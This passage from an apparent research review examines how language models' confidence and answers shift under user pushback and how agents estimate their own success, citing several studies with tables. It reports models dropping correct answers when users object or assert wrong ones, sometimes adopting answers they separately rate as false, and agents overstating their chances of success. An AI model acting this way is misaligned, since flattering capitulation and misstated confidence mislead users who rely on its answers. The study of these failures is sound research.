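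MTCal also improves the overall level of confidence more than it helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on TriviaQA, the Brier score over all turns falls only from 0.222 with sequence likelihood to 0.200 with MTCal. On NQ, MTCal scores 0.228, while always reporting 0.5 would score 0.25. A classifier trained on TriviaQA worked almost as well on the other two question sets, but it faced the same eight kinds of challenge there, so the test doesn't show how it would handle kinds it wasn't trained on.

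*ConfChat* uses MTCal's confidence to choose the words of the answer. At each step, it takes the five most probable next tokens and scores each as 0.4 times its probability plus 0.6 times its MTCal confidence. After a challenge, it also includes the candidates from the first turn, and a token that appears in both lists gets the sum of its two scores. This gives the first answer an advantage over a changed one. ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by about 1.3% on average and kept accuracy fairly stable afterwards. It did better than warning the model about malicious users or telling it its earlier confidence. But no challenge in this experiment supplied the right answer, so the test favors methods that make a model less likely to change its answer. ConfChat also needs a confidence estimate for five candidates at every step, which slows generation.

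### When surviving a challenge is evidence

These conversations stopped once the model changed its answer. In one of the paper's examples, Llama names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and MTCal's confidence is 0.65. The user says he doesn't think so, the model repeats its answer, and confidence rises to 0.69. The user then insults the model, it repeats its answer again, and confidence rises to 0.75. Finally, the model switches to Henry of Grosmont, which is wrong, confidence drops to 0.44, and the conversation ends.

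The model's rise in confidence in Henry IV could be correct even though the user has given it no reason to be more confident. This would require the model to keep right answers more often than wrong ones when challenged. Keeping an answer then multiplies the odds that it is right by the rate at which the model keeps right answers divided by the rate at which it keeps wrong ones.

The rise from 0.65 to 0.69 is justified if the model keeps right answers after the first challenge 1.2 times as often as wrong ones, for example 90% of the time compared with 75%. At these rates, confidence in Henry IV should fall to 0.43 if the model abandons it at the first challenge, so that the average over both outcomes is still 0.65, as the martingale property requires. The further rise to 0.75 requires a ratio of 1.35 at the second challenge.

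If the model defends right and wrong answers equally often, an answer's surviving a challenge is no evidence that it is right. Even when survival is evidence, the user's objection can outweigh it. Suppose real users challenge 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A challenge should then lower confidence from 0.65 to 0.38, and surviving it should raise confidence only to 0.43. A classifier trained on conversations in which every answer was challenged would instead give the surviving answer 0.69. MTCal would therefore need new training data from real users, even if the model and the questions stayed the same.

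### Doubting an answer and supplying another

An October 2026 preprint by Tran gives counts that help show how often a model keeps its right and wrong answers. Tran asks a model the same questions each time and changes only the user's second message, which separates the effect of what the user does (asking again, agreeing or objecting) from the effect of any answer the user supplies. Qwen2.5 7B got 119 of 200 TriviaQA questions right and 81 wrong.

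| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agrees and asks again | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
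| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

After the user stated the correct answer, the scoring program sometimes recorded the model as changing from a right answer to a wrong one. Most of these cases were scoring errors. The model's first answer was right, but it was in a form that the program handled inconsistently.

Tran concludes that models change their answers because of the answer the user supplies, not the objection itself. The evidence for this is strong when the model's first answer is wrong. In every full-sized comparison across the models and question sets, objecting with the correct answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. But the conclusion is too strong when the first answer is right. Qwen changed 71 right answers after a bare objection, more than twice as many as after an objection that came with a wrong answer. Seven of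 the eight challenges used by Zhang, Li and colleagues also supply no answer, so the fall in calibration they found can occur without a false suggestion.

These counts give little reason to think that an answer is more likely to be right because the model keeps it when the user asks again or objects. When the user asked again, 114 of the 119 right answers stayed right and all 81 wrong ones stayed wrong, 67 of them with identical wording. Even if Qwen repeated all 114 right answers word for word, only 63% of the repeated answers were right, compared with 59.5% of the original ones. After a bare objection, Qwen kept only 48 of the 119 right answers, while 69 of the 81 wrong answers were still wrong. The kept answers would be right more often than the original ones only if at least 37 of those 69 had changed from one wrong answer to another.

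Asking again left 81 errors uncorrected. Continuing to ask until turn 5 corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. A new chat was unlikely to help, because the model always chose the most probable next word and should therefore give nearly the same answer to the same question. Telling the model the correct answer, in various wordings, corrected between 75% and 95% of them.

Tran also let the model abstain. It abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, but also on 62% (about 71) of the answers that had stayed right. If it kept its other answers, about 43 of the 48 it still gave were right.

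### Four signals on the same conversations

For these conversations, Tran recorded verbalized confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and the output of a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict from the model's activations whether its first answer is right. Tran trained the probe only on first-turn answers and did not retrain it for the second turn. The table shows the average changes for Qwen2.5 7B.

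| User's second message | Accuracy | Verbalized | Sequence likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.025 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.007 | +0.15 |
| Agrees and asks again | −0.030 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.002 | +0.15 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | −0.150 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.258 | −0.03 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | +0.250 | −0.15 | +0.09 | −0.003 | +0.17 |

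When the user supplied the correct answer, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, but verbalized confidence still fell. Confidence seemed to fall with each further message, regardless of its content.

P(True) was most useful when the user suggested a wrong answer. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) was 0.845 lower for the new answer than for the old. So the model could adopt the user's answer and, when asked separately, rate it as almost certainly false. A system could use such a drop to detect that the model has given in to the user.

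The probe's output rose by 0.38 on wrong answers that stayed wrong when the user asked again, and by 0.64 on wrong answers that the user corrected. Tran concludes that the output tracks whichever answer the model keeps or adopts, rather than the truth. If the probe detected truth, its output should not have risen on the answers that stayed wrong.

The next table shows how well each signal worked before and after the user objected and stated a wrong answer. It covers the 195 questions with usable verbalized confidences at both turns.

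| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 49.7% → 37.5% | 0.56 → 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | 23.0% → 41.1% | 0.85 → 0.63 |
| P(True) | 22.0% → 20.3% | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| Probe | 11.8% → 26.0% | 0.85 → 0.65 |

After pushback, calibration appeared to worsen when confidence was measured by sequence likelihood or the probe, barely change when it was measured by P(True), and improve when it was verbalized. The improvement is doubtful because average verbalized confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.10 while accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.44, so the gap between them grew from 0.31 to 0.34 even though the ECE fell.

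The same signal can give different results in different studies. Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, and the ECE of verbalized confidence rose from 43.6% to 58.2% and that of P(True) from 31.4% to 38.3%. Only sequence likelihood got clearly worse in both studies. The two studies used different prompts and challenges, and Tran used far fewer questions. Anyone who claims that a model is calibrated or monotone under pushback therefore needs to state which signal the researchers read, how they asked for it and what the user said.

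Several of the Qwen2.5 7B results did not hold for other models:

- Verbalized confidence fell after all four messages on every question set for Qwen2.5 7B, but for no other model family with usable values. For Phi-4 it rose after all four.
- When the user asked again, sequence likelihood rose for three of four further models, the exception being Mistral 7B. P(True) stayed within 0.03 of its starting value in all four.
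- At first the probe seemed to rise on persistent errors in every model. When Tran tested it on questions that it had not seen in training, the rise remained at 0.32 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.20 for Llama 3 8B. For Qwen2 7B it was no longer clearly above zero, and for Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and (when the user asked again) Qwen2.5 14B the probe's output fell.

Tran found the disagreement between signals while exploring data collected to test two other predictions, so the disagreement needs its own test on newer and larger models. Tran had registered both predictions before collecting the data. The first was that verbalized confidence would rise under persuasion while the probe's output would not, but verbalized confidence fell. The second was that the probe would predict correctness after persuasion better than verbalized confidence did. The probe's advantage was 0.06, and the margin of error included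 zero.

### Attachment to first answers and overreaction to criticism

Models sometimes keep an answer when challenged and sometimes drop it at the first objection. To investigate why, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, varied whether the model could see its own first answer, which the previous experiments had left fixed. They found two opposing biases.

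The researchers asked each model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed the model its answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described a fictitious language model with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%, whose choice agreed with the tested model's, opposed it or was hidden. The researchers tracked the tested model's confidence in its first choice throughout, even if it later changed its answer. They calculated confidence from the model's logits, after a correction that brought it close to the model's actual accuracy.

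Stating the adviser's accuracy makes it possible to calculate how much the model's confidence should change. If the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds on its answer should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or 1.71, which is a confidence of 0.63. With two options, an ideal reasoner should switch only if its confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. This assumes that the model and the adviser make independent mistakes, which is debatable here because the model is told that both learned from the same dataset.

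The table shows how often models switched answers after opposing advice and, when they couldn't see their first answer, the ratio of their confidence change to the ideal change.

| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer shown | Movement after opposing advice | Movement after supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
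| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

The first bias is toward keeping a visible answer. Showing Gemma 3 12B its own answer, with no advice, left its confidence 0.21 above the ideal, and it never changed its answer. This bias disappeared when the researchers told the model that the displayed answer came from a different language model. It then switched 33.2% of the time when it could see that answer and 31.3% when it couldn't.

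The second bias is that models overreact to disagreement. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-way choice is no better than chance, so its opinion should have no effect. Yet when such an adviser disagreed and Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its own earlier answer, it switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 0.77. This threshold rose to 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 70%, whereas an ideal reasoner's thresholds would be 0.60 and 0.70. Supporting advice had only slightly more effect than it should, so these models don't simply defer to all advice.

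Both biases operate in an ordinary chat, because the model can see its earlier answer when the user objects, and they can cancel out. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 27B's confidence was 0.34 too low when its earlier answer was hidden and only 0.01 too high when it was shown. The apparent near-perfect calibration in the second case comes from two errors of similar size in opposite directions. GPT-4o overreacted more strongly, and its confidence was still 0.25 too low when its earlier answer was shown.

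If a model keeps an answer partly because it can see that it gave that answer, it has the same reason to keep wrong answers as right ones. Keeping an answer under pushback is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct. A researcher could reduce this attachment by attributing the first answer to another model before challenging it.

### What reported confidence predicts

A model's stated confidence may also reflect something other than correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models a question and then, separately, how confident they were in their answer. Each model later saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". No user pushed back, and the models didn't know about the later choice when they stated their confidence.

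Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well verbalized confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separates answers the model later gave from those it withheld. The second AUROC was higher by 0.16 on average over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. For confidence calculated from the probabilities of the answer options, the average difference was close to zero. The eight models included GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and four reasoning models, among them Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think.

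That gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence is about commitment. A gap would also appear if a model stated a rough estimate of correctness and withheld every answer below 0.7, because its stated confidence would predict its decision perfectly but correctness only roughly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that it shared with the option probabilities, which predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in the four non-reasoning models. If stated confidence were only a rough estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise. Yet the remainder still predicted the model's decision in all eight tests, with a median AUROC of 0.64, while its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance.

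The activations of Gemma 4 31B support the same interpretation. Immediately after the model answered, before it was given the choice to commit or abstain, a probe on its activations predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. Changing the activations along a direction specific to verbalized confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

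The argument is weaker for reasoning models. It treats the option probabilities as a measure of the evidence for an answer, but in reasoning models these probabilities are often close to 0 or 1 by the time the model answers. Verbalized confidence predicted correctness better than the option probabilities did in four of the seven tests on reasoning models that allowed the comparison.

If the finding carries over to conversations, a fall in stated confidence after a challenge may show that the model is about to back down, even if it has found no error in its answer. Qwen2.5 7B's behaviour in Tran's experiment doesn't fully fit this pattern. When the user agreed with it, its stated confidence fell by 0.10, but it nearly always kept its answer. A direct test would record stated confidence before each challenge and check whether it predicts which answers the model changes.

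## Experiments on fixed claims and on the final outcome of a task

When a model can change its answer, its confidence may rise because it has found a better one. This can't happen when the claim is fixed. Suppose a researcher asks a model how confident it is in each of 100 claims, 60 of them true, and asks again after supplying evidence about each. The same 60 claims are still true, so if the model is calibrated both times, its average confidence stays at 0.60. The evidence should raise its confidence in some claims and lower it in others, but if the average rises to 0.75, the model has become overconfident by 0.15.

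The martingale property derived earlier also rules out drift within any group of claims the model could have identified in advance, such as all the claims it rates at 0.80.

### Drift towards the initial leaning

He and colleagues looked for a particular kind of drift, in which a model that leans towards a claim talks itself further into it. They compared the probability of each claim before and after a step of reasoning and fitted a straight line to the changes:

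$$\Delta b = M \, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \text{error}$$

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for an ideal reasoner. If *M* is 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.9 gains 0.05 more than a claim that starts at 0.4.

One study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick on three kinds of question: whether events listed on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket would happen, whether opinions posted on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView were right, and whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It was given no special instructions, told to consider that it might be wrong, or told to argue only for its existing belief.

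The table covers the 18 combinations of model and instructions for each kind of question. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Questions | Step by step: positive scores | Average | Debate: positive scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 6 of 18 | −0.010 |
| Opinions | 18 of 18 | 0.102 | 17 of 18 | 0.072 |
| Paper reviews | 15 of 18 | 0.057 | 18 of 18 | 0.143 |

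With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations, and 48 of those were statistically significant. All three negative scores came from paper reviews with instructions to argue only for the existing belief, even though those instructions should produce the most entrenchment. The paper reports a higher average of 0.086 for these reviews, which matches the scores only if the minus signs are dropped. The paper also concludes that debate reduces entrenchment, but its table shows this only for forecasts and opinions, not for paper reviews.

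These slopes are per reasoning step, so small values can add up. After five steps at the average slope, a gap of 0.5 between two beliefs would grow to 0.60 for forecasts and 0.81 for opinions. Telling the models to be critical of their own views made little difference. DeepSeek R1 was the least entrenched model, with an average slope on opinions of 0.051, about half that of the others.

The score uses the slope and ignores the intercept β₀, so a model that added 0.1 to every belief would score zero even though its average confidence rose. A positive score also does not prove that low beliefs fell. With *M* = 0.1 and β₀ = 0, a belief of 0.9 rises by 0.09 and a belief of 0.1 rises by 0.01. Beliefs move away from the middle in both directions only if the fitted line crosses zero near 0.5.

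Another problem is that the tested models never stated these probabilities. GPT-4o read their reasoning and assigned a probability after each step, under instructions to judge as an independent observer. The scores may therefore partly measure how GPT-4o reacts to a one-sided argument. Ratings from three other models and two people correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but raters can agree on which claims look likely and still share a tendency to be swayed by later steps. Random error in the ratings is a less likely explanation, because if the first rating is too high by chance, the next will usually be lower, which pushes the score below zero.

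On the forecasting questions, combinations of model and instructions with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of zero went with a Brier score just under 0.25, and a score of 0.04 went with one above 0.25, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. This is a correlation across models and instructions, although He and colleagues describe it as causal. A model allowed to argue for only one side could forecast badly for other reasons too. They acknowledge that they did not show a link with accuracy for paper reviews, and the opinions have no answer key. The score is therefore good evidence of predictable updating but a doubtful substitute for accuracy outside forecasting.

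### Moving towards the truth without drifting

Those models only reasoned about what they already had, but the models in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* received new evidence. They assessed three kinds of biological hypotheses: whether a drug changes a gene's activity in a cancer cell line, whether a cell line depends on a gene, and whether a genetic variant shifts a trait. The evidence was up to 16 short summaries of related experiments. The researchers held back the experiment that directly tested each hypothesis and used its result as the answer key. They chose the hypotheses so that half were supported.

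The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without reasoning, and three versions of the Qwen model that they had trained for the task and named Ibis0. For 256 hypotheses in each of three areas, they asked each model for the probability *p* that the hypothesis was supported, first with no evidence and then after each of 16 pieces. They then plotted the average probability each model gave to the true label, which is *p* if the hypothesis is supported and 1 − *p* if it is not. This average was clearly higher with 16 pieces of evidence than with none in 19 of the 21 curves, one for each model in each area. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on gene dependency, where the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

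This rise is compatible with having no drift. Let *a* be the average confidence in the supported hypotheses and *b* the average confidence in the unsupported ones. With equal numbers of each,

$$\text{average on the true label} = \frac{a + (1-b)}{2}, \qquad \text{average confidence} = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

Useful evidence pushes *a* and *b* apart, which raises the average on the true label. It leaves average confidence alone if *a* rises as much as *b* falls, as in this invented example:

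| | No evidence | 16 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in supported hypotheses (*a*) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Confidence in unsupported hypotheses (*b*) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average on the true label | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The model can't predict the rise in its probability on the true label, because it has no access to the labels. A curve for the true label therefore shows whether a model learned from the evidence, but not whether its confidence drifted. If *a* rose from 0.20 to 0.50 and *b* from 0.20 to 0.30, the average probability on the true label would rise from 0.50 to 0.60, while average confidence would rise from 0.20 to 0.40.

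Such upward drift would correct a model whose probabilities started too low. Before training, the commercial models and the reasoning version of Qwen generally did start too low, given that half the hypotheses in the test were supported. Their low probabilities may still be reasonable, since they could reflect a prior that most hypotheses of this kind fail. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

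The final value of a curve is also a poor measure of how much the evidence helped. On genetic variants, one Ibis0 model gave the true label a probability of 0.729 with no evidence, and 16 pieces of evidence raised that by only 0.050. On gene dependency, the same model started near 0.5 and gained 0.181.

The researchers summed the changes in log odds, in decibans, to measure the effect of the evidence separately. The model that moved furthest towards the truth had the worst Brier score. The Brier scores and AUROCs below come from a larger set of 6,000 hypotheses.

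| Model | Movement towards the truth | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no reasoning | 4.37 decibans | 0.334 | 0.66 |
| Ibis0 (classifier) | 3.65 decibans | 0.177 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.39 decibans | 0.277 | 0.75 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

The movement of 4.37 decibans, which multiplies the odds on the truth by 2.7, is an average over large moves in both directions, and the Brier score heavily penalises the confident mistakes among them. To check whether the moves were the right size, the researchers compared hypotheses with similar starting confidence. After a rise of 10 decibans, the odds that a hypothesis is supported should be ten times the odds after no change. For the untrained Qwen model without reasoning, they were only about 1.3 times as high, so its updates were roughly eight times too large.

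The untrained models all overreacted to some degree. Only one model, an Ibis0 version that states its probability without reasoning, had updates close to the right size, at 0.89 deciban of real change for each deciban of movement. The Ibis0 classifier had the best overall accuracy, as measured by Brier score, but its figure was only 0.41. It also gave about 1 deciban of extra weight to evidence that came early, although the same evidence should have the same effect in any order.

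### Confidence that a task will succeed

The most important fixed claim for an agent is usually that its current run will succeed. A run is one attempt at a task from the first step to the last, and outcome confidence is the agent's confidence, partway through a run, that the run will succeed. Outcome confidence should not drift either, even though the agent is making progress.

Suppose an agent reports 0.5 confidence that it will complete a task and is about to open a file. Its confidence will rise to 0.8 if the file contains what it needs and fall to 0.2 if not. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is 0.5, which matches its current report. If the two values were 0.8 and 0.6, the average would be 0.7, and the agent should already report 0.7. Its confidence should therefore rise after a successful step only if it would have fallen had the step failed.

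This is harder to check in practice because runs end at different times. Suppose 100 runs start with a confidence of 0.5. By step 10, confidence has risen to 0.8 in half of them and fallen to 0.2 in the other half. By step 20, all the runs that were at 0.8 have ended, 40 in success and 10 in failure, and the others are still going.

| Step | Runs still going | Average confidence in those runs | Average over all 100 runs |
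|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The last column counts each finished run as 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If we averaged only the runs still going, confidence would appear to drop sharply between steps 10 and 20, although no run's confidence changed without good reason. If runs that were bound to fail ended early instead, the same mistake would make confidence appear to rise steadily.

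Checking *calibration* on the unfinished runs is still valid, because the agent knows at step 20 that its run hasn't ended. Of the 50 remaining runs in the example, 10 should succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define calibration over whole runs this way, as the counterpart of per-turn calibration, with a separate check at each checkpoint. They tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that pooling the checkpoints, like pooling the turns of a conversation, could hide overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

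### Why confidence in each step is not enough

Many agents report how likely each step is to be right, but multiplying these numbers does not reliably give the chance that the whole run succeeds, even when each number is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a single coin toss. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If the first step instead succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

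For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. The product is right only when ρ is zero. With more steps, the range of possibilities can become very wide. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time and all must succeed, the product is 0.35, but the true chance could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

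Lin and colleagues tested real agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out through text commands. For both models tested, later steps were more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had. Multiplying the success rates of single steps therefore underestimated the chance of completing a sequence of more than a few steps. This multiplication also assumes that a failed step ruins the run, which is false for an agent that can repeat a failed search.

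Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, tried three simpler summaries of the step confidences: the last, the average and the lowest in each run. They compared a standard agent with one that kept its earlier confidences and its reasons for doubt in its context. The table gives the expected calibration error for predicting whether a run succeeded. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

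| Task and agent | Last | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.255 |
| ALFWorld, doubts kept | 0.109 | 0.160 | 0.104 |
| WebShop, standard | 0.335 | 0.342 | 0.329 |
| WebShop, doubts kept | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.138 |

ECE has no sign, so these figures don't directly show whether the agents were overconfident or underconfident. But using the lowest confidence can only reduce a run's score, and it reduced the error in all four rows, which suggests overconfidence, although the difference for the standard WebShop agent is tiny. Even the lowest confidence may be too high, because if every step has to succeed, a run can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest step and will usually be less likely.

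Keeping the doubts in context cut the error by a third to two thirds. Part of this improvement could come from the agent succeeding more often, which would by itself make an overconfident agent look better calibrated.

The best summary of per-step confidence also seems to vary between models. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested five models on tool-use tasks, most with a simulated customer. On 114 telecom tasks, they computed the probability each model assigned to the words of its actions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the probability at the first step tended to be lower for successful runs than for failed ones (AUROC 0.23), but the average over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.73. For GPT-4o mini, the first step gave 0.61 and the average 0.38. Results on so few tasks are noisy, but they give no reason to trust any one summary without testing it on the model in question.

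Bouchard and Chauhan often got better results by running the agent three more times and checking how much the runs agreed. The extra runs take a lot of compute, and the method can only score a finished run. None of these AUROC results shows whether the agents were overconfident.

### Training an agent to predict its own success

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) measured outcome confidence more directly by having Qwen2.5-7B state at every step how likely the current run was to succeed. Before training, the model was badly overconfident. It succeeded in 20.1% of ALFWorld runs, but in one test with random sampling switched off, it gave a probability of exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks.

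The agent's average confidence over all steps was 0.475, although only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs. This percentage is lower than the share of runs that succeeded because failed runs contributed more steps. The two rates imply that a failed run lasted about four times as long as a successful one. The ECE was 0.277 over the first three steps and 0.419 over all steps, so the agent's confidence did not fall nearly enough as a run went on.

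Hathidara then trained the agent with reinforcement learning. In each round, the agent attempted each of four tasks six times. The reward for each stated confidence was 1 minus the squared difference between that confidence and the attempt's final outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier score is the average of these squared differences. The table shows the results for four variants of this reward, each with a small added term to influence how spread out the confidences were.

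| ALFWorld | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, all steps | 0.475 | 0.082–0.163 |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| ECE, first three steps | 0.277 | 0.051–0.133 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |

Much of the improvement comes from learning that success is rare, as Hathidara points out. An agent that reported 0.057 at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, about the same as the worst of the trained variants. Over the first three steps, always reporting 0.201 would give a Brier score of 0.161, slightly worse than the trained agents. The AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share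 that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Training didn't noticeably change how often the agent succeeded.

The length of failed runs can also make a confidence score look more informative than it is. If late steps mostly belong to failed runs, a score that falls with every step will rank steps well even if it ignores what happened in the run. Hathidara checked for this in a separate experiment by training the model on recorded runs and comparing its AUROC with that of a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output.

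| Task | Before training | After training | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld (text adventure games) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The simple predictor did better on two of the three tasks. Lin and colleagues similarly found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. But training did improve the confidence scores in a way that step number and output length don't explain. After Hathidara removed the part those two could explain, the trained model's AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 for the untrained model.

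The live ALFWorld agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail. Training improved its ranking of steps even at the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, raising the AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the *same* task, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 after it, with no clear gain for any variant. The confidence of an agent like this could help decide at the outset which tasks to hand to a person, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular attempt had started to go wrong. On TextWorld, training raised the AUROC for attempts at the same task by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, but there was no gain over the whole run.
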